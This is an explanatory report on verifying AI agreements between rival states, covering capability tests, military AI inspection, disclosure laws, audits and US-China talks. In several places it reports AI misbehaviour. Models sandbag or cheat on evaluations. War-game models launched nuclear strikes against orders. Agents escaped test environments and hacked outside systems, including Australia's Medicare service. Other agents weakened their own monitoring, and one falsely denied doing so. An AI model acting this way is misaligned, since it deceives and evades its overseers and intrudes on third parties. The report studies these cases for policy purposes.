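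Scher and Thiergart identify three requirements for testing the capabilities of a rival's model: the verifier must test the right model, neither side may learn the other's secrets, and the test must be effective. Commitments can link the tested weights to the weights in use, and confidential computing could keep the test private if the hardware were secure enough. Even if both methods worked perfectly, verifiers would still need an effective test, and the science of such tests is at an early stage.

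A competent verifier should be able to reproduce the right answer in compute accounting and re-running, but the result of a capability test depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt. Testers who try ten times have an 18 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and those who try 100 times have an 87 percent chance. Better prompts, access to tools or some extra training could raise the chance of success on each attempt.

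If testers get a model to do a task, that proves it can, but a failure may only mean that they gave up too early. A developer therefore gains by testing badly if an agreement forbids models with a certain capability. The rival would want its own experts to spend weeks testing the model with full access, but a laboratory would refuse that kind of access.

The model may also perform worse on a test than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train it to fail whenever it recognises a test, or the model could do so without anyone intending it. Harack and colleagues list sandbagging among the open-ended challenges of model evaluation and recommend that states keep some tests secret so that developers can't train models to fool them. But a laboratory has good reason to worry that a secret test is an attempt to copy its model, so they also suggest developing ways to show that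 a private test does only what its owner says.

Tests can also overstate what a model can do. The American standards agency NIST warns that cheating on tests of AI agents is already starting to cause evaluators difficulty, and that more capable models may find new ways to cheat. A model that passes by exploiting a flaw in the test hasn't shown that it can do the real task. To detect this, verifiers would need to read the record of how the model reached its answer, which exposes more of its behaviour than a score does.

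Published results rarely provide enough information to verify a developer's claims about its model. *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims by 12 model creators about their models and could directly verify only 21 percent from the information released with the claims. Ambiguous wording and incomplete descriptions of the method were among the most common reasons. Rival governments could avoid both problems by agreeing on an exact procedure beforehand, but the developer could then prepare its model for it.

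Cryptography is also less useful for judging whether a model's answers are dangerous than for checking calculations. Judging whether a model's advice would help someone make a pathogen may require an expert's opinion or a laboratory experiment. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites earlier mathematical results showing limits on how far a short proof can replace a full check when a computation relies on such outside answers, even when nothing has to be kept secret.

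Between rivals, capability tests work better for triggering extra precautions than for clearing a model as safe. An agreement could require stronger security and closer monitoring as soon as either side's testers showed that a model could do something dangerous. Letting developers avoid these requirements by passing a test would reward those whose testers found the least.

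## Whether limits on military AI can be verified

Training compute is a poor guide to which military systems a rival has reason to fear. A commercial chatbot may take 10²⁶ FLOP to train without threatening any state's missiles. A far smaller program that reads radar signals, picks targets or advises a nuclear commander can make a rival expect a surprise attack, and its developer could train it with far less compute than the thresholds in the draft agreements. The finished program may not need AI chips either. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) notes that ordinary processors may be enough for small drones.

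### How a small system can unsettle a rival

In September 1983 Soviet computers reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts how Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was supposed to notify his superiors so that they could strike back, instead correctly decided that the alarm was false. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles.

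The odds also favored him. Suppose a warning system never misses an attack but gives one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack in any year is one in 1,000. About 99 of every 100 alarms are then false. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, 10 of every 11 alarms would still be false, but officers who had seen the system perform well for years would be less likely to doubt it.

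Officers also need time to question a warning. A missile fired from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and leaders have to fit the warning, any checks and their decision into that time. The American armed forces are developing a network, Joint All-Domain Command and Control, that uses AI to organise and analyse incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and communications into the network. Faster analysis could give leaders more time to think, but if both sides adopt it, each may expect the other to act sooner and plan to do the same.

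AI could also threaten a country's ability to strike back after a nuclear attack, which strategists call its second-strike capability. Submarines and mobile launchers provide this ability because they are hard to find. A program that could pick them out of sonar recordings or satellite images might take little compute to train. A state that expected to lose its missiles would have a reason to fire them early, even if its fear was mistaken. A navy could prove that its software can't find a rival's submarines only by showing the rival how it searches for them.

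A rival may not know who or what is making the decisions. If an uncrewed ship fires on a patrol boat, the boat's government has to guess whether an admiral ordered the attack, an officer approved a computer's suggestion, or the software failed. Governments usually settle such incidents by showing each other evidence of what happened, but a government has little evidence to offer if it can't explain why its own AI fired or promise that it won't fire again.

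Using large language models at headquarters could make decisions there just as hard to interpret. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes an experiment in which five off-the-shelf models played the leaders of rival states. All of them escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In a later study of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk. These were role-playing exercises with models that are now out of date, so they are weak evidence about how a real command system would behave. But they are a reason not to assume that more capable models will be more cautious.

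### Software that changes after the inspectors leave

A missile that chooses its own targets can look exactly like one that doesn't. Lamberth and Scharre point out that an observer may be able to see an autonomous vehicle's sensors but not the algorithm that uses them. The neutron detector used under the INF Treaty worked because the warheads were physically different, but two drones with different software may have no physical difference to measure.

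Even inspectors who read a weapon's software learn only what the weapon does that day. Its owner can install a different version after they leave, which is much quicker than building another missile or an enrichment plant. Lamberth and Scharre consider inspections a weak option until someone solves this problem.

One proposal is to fit each weapon with a device that alerts inspectors whenever its software changes, but an army that fixed a fault just before a conflict would set off the alarm at the worst time. Another is to build the approved code into a chip or memory that nobody can rewrite, but then the owner could not fix any flaws found later.

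### CSET's mechanisms

In *AI Verification*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Mittelsteadt argues that inspectors need to see only a few of a weapon's subsystems to determine whether it contains AI and, if so, which functions the AI can control. Many experts had assumed that inspectors would need to read all of the weapon's software, since any part they missed could hide the forbidden program.

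Inspectors could check whether a drone can fire without a human decision even if its owner keeps most subsystems closed, including the operating system and fuel management. They assume that every closed subsystem contains AI. The owner opens the subsystem that releases weapons, and inspectors trace where its instructions can come from. The drone fails the inspection if an instruction to fire can come from a closed subsystem. A short program called a checkpoint can make this easier to judge by accepting only certain instructions from certain sources. For example, it might accept coordinates from a navigation AI but reject a command to fire.

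Inspectors could also open the drone and look for AI chips, without reading any code. If the weapons subsystem has no AI chip and isn't connected to a part that has one, AI probably doesn't control it. Mittelsteadt recommends this as a first pass. He expects large drones and other expensive autonomous systems to need AI chips because they have to react quickly.

His other mechanisms are meant to show that a weapon has not changed since its inspection. Inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a later hash, or fit a device that regularly computes the hash and transmits it. They could instead keep a copy of the code, scrambled by its owner so that it still runs but nobody can read it. Or they could fit a sensor that learns the electromagnetic radiation the weapon's electronics normally emit and reports any unfamiliar pattern.

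| Mechanism | What it can establish | Main gap | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open subsystems and checkpoints | AI in the closed parts can't give the command to fire | Current designs may be hard to divide this way | Code in the open subsystems, which may help a hacker |
| Search for AI chips | The weapons subsystem has no AI chip | Ordinary processors can also run AI | Parts and layout, but little about the code |
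| Hash of approved code | The code is the same as at the inspection | Changes between checks, unless a device reports constantly | When the owner updates the code |
| Scrambled code | The code is the same as at the inspection | The best methods took about a day to crack, as of 2021 | What the code can do, and some of its weaknesses |
| Emissions sensor | The weapon is running the code it ran at the inspection | Wear, power lines and radar jamming also change emissions | Fragments of the code, usually garbled |

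The emissions sensor has the most impressive test result. In research funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency, a nearly identical method detected malicious software more than 99 percent of the time. But in arms control the suspected cheat owns the device and can practise on it. False alarms would matter too, because if each of 5,000 drones gave one every 1,000 days, inspectors would have five to investigate every day.

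Large drone fleets are also hard to inspect. If a state had secretly altered 100 of those 5,000 drones, inspectors would need to examine about 150 at random for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered drone.

Mittelsteadt doesn't expect these tools to stop a determined cheat, but he thinks a state that is unsure whether it would be caught may decide not to cheat. He presents them as ideas for engineers to develop, and several depend on devices that nobody has built.

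Even if all of them worked, they would show only that a person gives the command to fire, which is less than "human control" suggests. Suppose AI in a closed subsystem chooses a target and an officer has five seconds to approve it. The drone would pass because the officer gives the command. Inspectors could learn more from the officer's orders and training, or from records of how often officers reject the computer's choices, but sharing these would show a rival a great deal about how the army fights.

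### Keeping humans in nuclear decisions

According to Lamberth and Scharre, whether arms control succeeds depends on how desirable and how feasible it is. States are more willing to limit a weapon if it has little military value or seems especially cruel or destabilising. A limit is more feasible if the rule is clear, states can follow it and check that others do, and few countries have to agree. Lamberth and Scharre also find that a treaty's legal status makes little difference. States usually comply because they fear a rival will retaliate in kind.

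In November 2024 the United States and China agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This commitment does well on most of these conditions. Neither side has an obvious need to let a computer launch its missiles, both can comply without giving up a weapon, and only two governments had to agree. But neither can check on the other. The statement includes no means of verification, and Lamberth and Scharre give AI in nuclear command as an example of something an adversary probably couldn't observe. Neither government is likely to let the other inspect the computers its nuclear forces depend on.

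The commitment is also narrow, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A program that detects an attack, estimates its size or recommends a response can shape that decision while formally leaving it to a person. The commitment would therefore have allowed the Soviet system that raised the false alarm in 1983.

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, reports that China's account of the September 2026 summit includes the broader statement that "AI must be kept under human control". This might cover warning systems, but it is too vague to tell what would violate it. Lonergan notes that the dialogue and incident channel from the same summit also have no means of verification or enforcement.

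### Limits on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are much more useful to armies than automated nuclear launch, so governments are less willing to limit them. On 21 November 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of experts to draft an international instrument on these weapons in 2027 and 2028, but put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any of the three could block a treaty.

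An earlier provisional draft by the same group, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) from December 2025, indicates what the rules might contain. It defines a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator's intervention, and it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also be able to deactivate the weapon in time, and should prevent it from significantly changing its own mission through machine learning.

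Under the draft, each state would check its own compliance, with no international inspections. It would review the legality of its new weapons and investigate its own incidents, and it could choose to share its review practices with others. Some of the draft's limits are easy to measure, such as how long a drone may operate or how many attacks it may make, but the army that launched the drone holds the records.

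Another weakness is that the references to human judgement and control are unclear. In a statement in the United Nations transcripts, Turkey said that they set no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct control. Two armies could therefore accept the same words and give their operators very different roles.

The experts also narrowed the draft. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks on 3 September, records the chair explaining why he removed one paragraph. He said some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria's delegate regretted the deletion because the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing. Without rules on manufacturing, an agreement depends more on how armies use their weapons in war,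 when outsiders have the least access. The group adopted its report by consensus the next day.

A simpler rule might be easier to keep. The ICRC's *Working paper on critical elements for inclusion in a legally binding instrument* (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Lamberth and Scharre's finding that complete bans usually hold better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances favours this proposal. Compliance would still be hard to verify, because a drone that attacks only vehicles can look the same as one that attacks people.

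For that reason, Lamberth and Scharre suggest that states worried about swarms of small drones could ban all armed small drones, whatever their software. Inspectors could recognise an armed small drone much more easily than an autonomous one. Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missiles, because a limit on only those with nuclear warheads would have been harder to check. But the ban would also cover drones that people steer, and armies that rely on them would refuse it. Lamberth and Scharre note that a ban is easier before armed forces depend on a weapon, and for small armed drones that time has probably passed.

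It may not be too late to limit fully autonomous weapons before they are widely used. Activists told the Associated Press that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet in wide use, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Armies will have time to adopt them during two more years of drafting.

### Rules of behaviour for uncrewed systems

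A rule about how an uncrewed ship behaves near other vessels avoids most of these problems. Lamberth and Scharre propose an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vessels, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The new agreement could set out how an uncrewed ship should act when it meets another vessel, and how an armed one should signal that it is about to use force. Each navy could write its own software, since the rule would apply only to the ship's behaviour.

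This limit meets more of their conditions than the other two. Navies would give up little of military value. The United States and China could start by themselves, building on the rules they already have for crewed ships. Each side could also check the other with its own radar and cameras, without asking for access or revealing its code.

If a type of ship kept the rule in 200 encounters, observers could be fairly confident that it broke the rule less than 1.5 percent of the time, but they would have to start counting again after a software update. Good behaviour in peacetime would also be weak evidence of what the ship would do in a war.

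Accidents are the other weakness. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both refrained from bombing cities. That restraint collapsed after German bombers flew off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake, and Britain bombed Berlin in return. A software fault could have the same effect at sea, so an agreement would need a way for the two navies to compare evidence before either responded.

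### Building the missing science

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory argue that AI researchers should take a leading role in making military AI verifiable. They think diplomats can't do this alone, because nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

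Fujimoto and Benz want researchers to define dangerous capabilities precisely enough for rival governments to accept the definitions. Governments would also need to agree on which weights, code, training data and logs inspectors could see, and several parties would have to do the checking instead of each state checking itself. Fujimoto and Benz consider human oversight critical until such definitions exist. They also propose research on how to detect a gradual loss of human control, which might help when an officer has only five seconds to approve a target.

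One of their proposals is to limit the computing power used for military AI. They suspect that compute is more closely related to risk in military systems than in AI generally, and they call for experiments to test this. If they are right, verification would be much easier, but their own account of 1983 is a reason to doubt it, since that system was dangerous because of its place in the chain of nuclear command.

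Fujimoto and Benz concede that armed forces may not open their systems however good the tools become. They compare military AI with biology, where the many civilian uses and private and public laboratories have also hindered inspections. The seismologists who prepared for a nuclear test ban are a better precedent for their plan, but the seismologists had a physical signal to measure, and AI researchers would first have to find an equivalent.

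### Whether a promise helps if nobody can check it

The case for relying on declared rules of conduct is that no government wants to start a war by accident. Each has reasons to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons and to stop its ships from firing by mistake, so it needs less monitoring than a state that could gain by cheating. Lamberth and Scharre give examples of restraint without a formal agreement, including how the United States and the Soviet Union limited their deployment of anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. Lonergan treats the new American and Chinese arrangements as confidence-building measures that could make accidental escalation less likely.

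Sceptics can answer that such a promise changes little if the state would have acted that way anyway, and that otherwise the state may cheat. Fear of retaliation in kind can't prevent cheating that a rival never sees. The temptation to cheat may also be greatest in a crisis. A government that expected an attack to kill its leaders might want its missiles to launch without their order, whatever it had promised.

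Declared rules are probably enough for uncrewed ships, because each navy can see what the other's ships do and respond. The sceptics are right that such rules are not enough for autonomous weapons. An army can gain by giving its drones more autonomy and can hide the change in software, so a promise to limit that autonomy would mostly restrain the countries that intended to keep it.

The nuclear commitment falls between these cases. It can't reassure a government that already suspects its rival of automating its missiles, but it could help inside each government, where an official who opposed such a plan could cite the president's agreement. The two countries could extend the commitment to warning systems by promising that a person will check the evidence for any alarm before it is reported to their leaders as an attack. This promise would be just as hard to verify, but it would cover the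 stage at which Petrov had to decide, and neither country would have to reveal anything about its forces to make it.

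## What laboratories and governments disclose today

Armies publish very little about their AI, and companies publish much more. Since 2025 several governments have also required the largest developers to describe their safety precautions and report accidents. Legislators wrote these rules to protect the public, but the rules also affect how much a rival can learn without spying, and how soon a government hears about an accident that it may have to explain to another country.

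### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including later fine-tuning. They must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, though they can leave out trade secrets. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

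Accident reports are confidential. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office may pass these reports to the federal government but doesn't have to.

New York rewrote its RAISE Act to follow California's framework. From January 2027 the act will apply to frontier developers above the same revenue threshold but give them only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

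The European Union's AI Act sets a compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine their developers.

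The European notice is the closest thing in force to the advance declaration in Daley's reference case, because it can arrive before training ends. But its threshold is probably less than a tenth of the compute used in the largest runs, so the notice alone does little to identify the runs that would worry a rival. The Commission also has no duty to tell Beijing or Washington what it learns.

### Models that never leave the company

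A rival has good reason to care about models that a laboratory keeps for its own staff, since companies don't always release their best ones. California's law partly covers these models. A large developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, so state officials may learn about an unreleased model from them, but competitors and foreign governments can't.

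The European Union's AI Act applies to models that companies place on the European market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. A developer that used a model only to speed up its own research could therefore fall largely outside the Act.

This exemption is already in dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, and the Commission has reportedly asked the companies how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers think the exemption means the law does not cover such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

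Military systems are a larger gap. The AI Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the American state laws apply to commercial developers, not to the Pentagon. Rivals therefore learn nothing from these laws about targeting or missile-warning software.

### What the laws would have caught

In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. It did so during an internal training and evaluation exercise, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia's government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the breach "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's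 *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

On the public facts, California's law probably didn't require a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident covers four situations:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
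- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The breach injured nobody, and no public information suggests that the model deceived OpenAI. Even if SB 53 had applied, it would have required OpenAI to report the breach to California but not to the owner of the computers the model entered.

Australia is an American ally, so the delay caused anger but was not dangerous. If the same model had entered a Chinese health database, Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion to American servers in June and heard no explanation until September. They would have had good reason to suspect an intelligence operation, and American officials might have known no more about the intrusion than the investigators did.

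OpenAI has since become much more open about such events. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). Four days later it described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken their own safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026).

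The false denial looks like the deception in California's fourth category. It counts only if it showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. The developer is the first to judge that, and two honest companies could easily reach different answers.

Lists like OpenAI's are useful to researchers, but a rival can't use them to tell which laboratory has its models under control. If one laboratory has 20 incidents in a year and finds 16, while another has 100 and finds 10, the second publishes the shorter list and looks safer. A laboratory that monitors its agents closely is therefore worse off for publishing what it finds, unless an outsider can compare how thoroughly each laboratory monitors.

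### What auditors could add

Outside auditors could make that comparison. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent experts use non-public information to check companies' safety and security claims. They argue that publication alone is not enough, because many important details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

The audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, how well it protects its weights, and how its managers make safety decisions. Auditors would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

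Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors need more access to reach higher levels.

| Level | What auditors can conclude | What it takes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mostly the properties of a particular system | Heavy reliance on information the company provides | The best of current practice; recommended for all frontier AI |
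| 2 | A broader judgement about risks across the company | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's word | A near-term goal for the companies closest to the frontier |
| 3 | A judgement that takes less for granted | Wider examination of systems and internal processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | That the company is not deceiving them about anything significant | The deepest and most secure access | Not yet feasible |

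Depending on the level, auditors might examine a model's internal workings, how the company trained it, how the company divides its chips between projects, and the minutes of management meetings. They might also interview staff. To protect secrets, a few of the auditors could read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

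The second level is probably enough for a customer or an insurer, because a court can punish a company that lies to its auditor. A rival government has no such remedy and would worry most about deliberate deception, so it would need the fourth level, which nobody can yet provide. It would also want a say in choosing the auditors, since the Chinese government, for example, is unlikely to trust an American firm paid by an American laboratory and accredited by an American agency.

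Brundage and colleagues define the frontier by distance from the leader instead of by a fixed amount of compute, and include general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The leading open-weight models trail by roughly four to ten months, so the definition would cover their developers, including several Chinese ones. It also adjusts as the technology advances, whereas the fixed figures in the state laws will cover more companies each year. A revenue threshold could miss a laboratory that is funded by investors and trains a frontier model but sells almost nothing.

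Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, after a change to the model, its surrounding software or the way people use it. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when one stops being true. Slow-changing matters such as management could have periodic reviews. A major release or a serious accident would trigger a new review, and software would monitor smaller changes. Illinois's annual audits would need similar arrangements to stay informative between visits.

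Companies that hire their own auditors can also shop for lenient ones. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants of American public companies.

### Whether a laboratory can afford to pause

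In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that critics cited the decision that November in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". A pledge to pause regardless of what others do is hard to keep in a race, because only the laboratory that pauses loses ground, and the danger remains if its rivals carry on.

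A laboratory could instead promise to pause as long as its rivals do. This resembles the trust dilemma Katzke and Futerman describe, but a company that keeps training while the others pause may win customers and investors, so the temptation to cheat is greater. Such a promise does little good unless each laboratory can find out what the others are doing, and current disclosure rules don't make that possible.

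Suppose two American laboratories agree to train no model above a certain size for six months, and one starts a secret run on the first day. If training takes four months and testing takes two, California requires no public report on the model until the pause is over. If the laboratory keeps the model for internal use, it never has to publish one. The confidential summary might reach the Office of Emergency Services sooner, but the other laboratory would not see it. A notice to the European Commission wouldn't help the other laboratory either.

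A regulator that already receives confidential reports could also collect records of large training runs and tell the participants only whether everyone was below the limit, which is the narrow yes-or-no answer that Daley's filterability requires. Unlike a competitor, a regulator can demand cloud bills and question employees. Government involvement would also help with competition law, because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

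Better information might not have kept Anthropic to its pledge, because certainty that its rivals were still training would have given it an even stronger reason to drop it. Disclosure makes a pause safer only if rivals are willing to pause too. It also has to cover every laboratory that could take the lead, and no American regulator can guarantee that for laboratories in China.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

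The two governments now at least talk about AI. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September, as part of trade talks in the United States. China's commerce ministry said the dialogue falls under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

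At a meeting in New York before Xi's state visit, American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Lonergan recounts that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented it as a move "from opaque to more transparency". By the end of Xi's visit on 25 September, the two sides had agreed to hold a continuing dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to have a communication channel for incidents.

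The American and Chinese announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, but the White House calls the subject "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese government calls it AI. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term. The next exchange would take place "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text.

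The difference in names is probably just branding, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in general rather than in researchers' narrower sense. But it could still affect which incidents must be reported, because someone could argue that a fault in a small drone-targeting program was an AI incident but not an SI incident. The two sides could remove this doubt by listing the kinds of system they mean.

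Neither government has said which incidents count, who would staff the channel, or what should happen after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that, unless the two governments agree on these points, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Chinese commentary has raised the same questions. Soon after the summit, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that the negotiators had been short of time and planned to take up specific problems in November. Its *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the China-US AI dialogue in November discuss?") suggests that the two countries first agree on what a major risk is and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what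 should happen if one side fails to report. Setting consequences for failing to report would make the channel more than a voluntary measure, and applying them would require verifying that an unreported incident had happened.

In the same article, California state senator Jerry McNerney told Yuyuan Tantian that cooperation might move slowly in Washington but that California could start building trust and a framework by itself. California already collects the incident reports that such an arrangement would need, although a state can't speak for American intelligence agencies or the military.

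Wu reports that the two governments also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. It is unclear which channel the governments would use if a military AI system caused an incident.

### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Early that month Bessent told an American audience that work on a new round had begun and that the two governments were still setting up the channel, according to *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Neither side had announced a date by 17 November. A week later the caption to a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the exchange as scheduled for that month. No result was public by early December.

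Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A drone that chose its own target during a battle would break the first rule, but it might comply with the second as long as a person had launched the operation.

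China's account is even vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi as calling for coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It does not mention a military agreement, the dialogue or the incident channel. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The presidents could clarify it in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

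They also disagree about who should make the rules. Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen gathering, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China wants the United Nations to be the main forum, and its foreign ministry repeated that position in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). One advantage of a channel between two governments is that it doesn't require them to settle this disagreement.

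### What the Cold War suggests

Lonergan classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI development and leave the balance of power between them unchanged. Both governments have reason to avoid accidental escalation. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, China warned of strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts.

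The Cold War hotline of 1963 gave leaders a way to talk but no list of what they had to report. The United States and the Soviet Union partly filled that gap in 1971 with an agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, under which neither side gave up any weapons. Each side had to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. They also had to report unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems if these could create such a risk, and to give advance notice of certain missile launches towards the other's territory. The September 2026 arrangement resembles the hotline, and the governments still need an equivalent of the 1971 list.

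The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 may be an even closer parallel, because it was a civilian accident that crossed borders. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout, two days after the explosion. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires prompt notification of nuclear accidents whose effects could reach other countries. The convention works partly because fallout eventually exposes a state that stays silent. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may leave no trace, or only traces that look like an ordinary cyberattack, so a state could more easily hide the accident.

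A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China declined a call between the two countries' defence ministers, according to the Pentagon. Governments may be most reluctant to talk when they most need to, since answering can look like weakness or an admission of guilt. Regular test messages and named duty officers would help by making calls routine, though leaders could still decide not to use the channel.

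### Comparing the measures

The measures below differ mainly in how much a government has to reveal and which mistakes they could prevent. None would stop a state that intended to build a dangerous system in secret.

| Measure | What it reveals | What it costs | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Only what a government chooses to say | Very little: staff and secure equipment | Retaliation for an accident before anyone has asked about it |
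| Incident notification | Weaknesses in a laboratory's controls, and sometimes a new capability | Domestic reporting rules, and embarrassment | Mistaking a runaway agent for an attack |
| Advance notice of large training runs | The pace and scale of development | Some loss of secrecy | Panic over a sudden and unexpected lead |
| Joint testing | A model's abilities and perhaps its safeguards | Skilled staff and secure access | Disputes about what a particular model can do |
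| Shared evaluation methods | How each side looks for danger | Experts' time, and the risk that developers train for the test | Disputes caused by incompatible tests |

The two governments could make the hotline useful soonest, and its weaknesses do no obvious harm. Incident notification is more valuable, but it would be better limited to incidents in which an AI system entered, damaged or disrupted something in the other country, whether or not anyone was hurt. Those incidents are the most likely to look hostile, and they should be much rarer than cases of the kind OpenAI publishes. If notification covered every case of that kind, and ten laboratories each had 19 a year, the duty officers would receive an alert about every two days and might stop treating them as urgent. If it covered only incidents that killed or injured someone, it would miss the Medicare breach.

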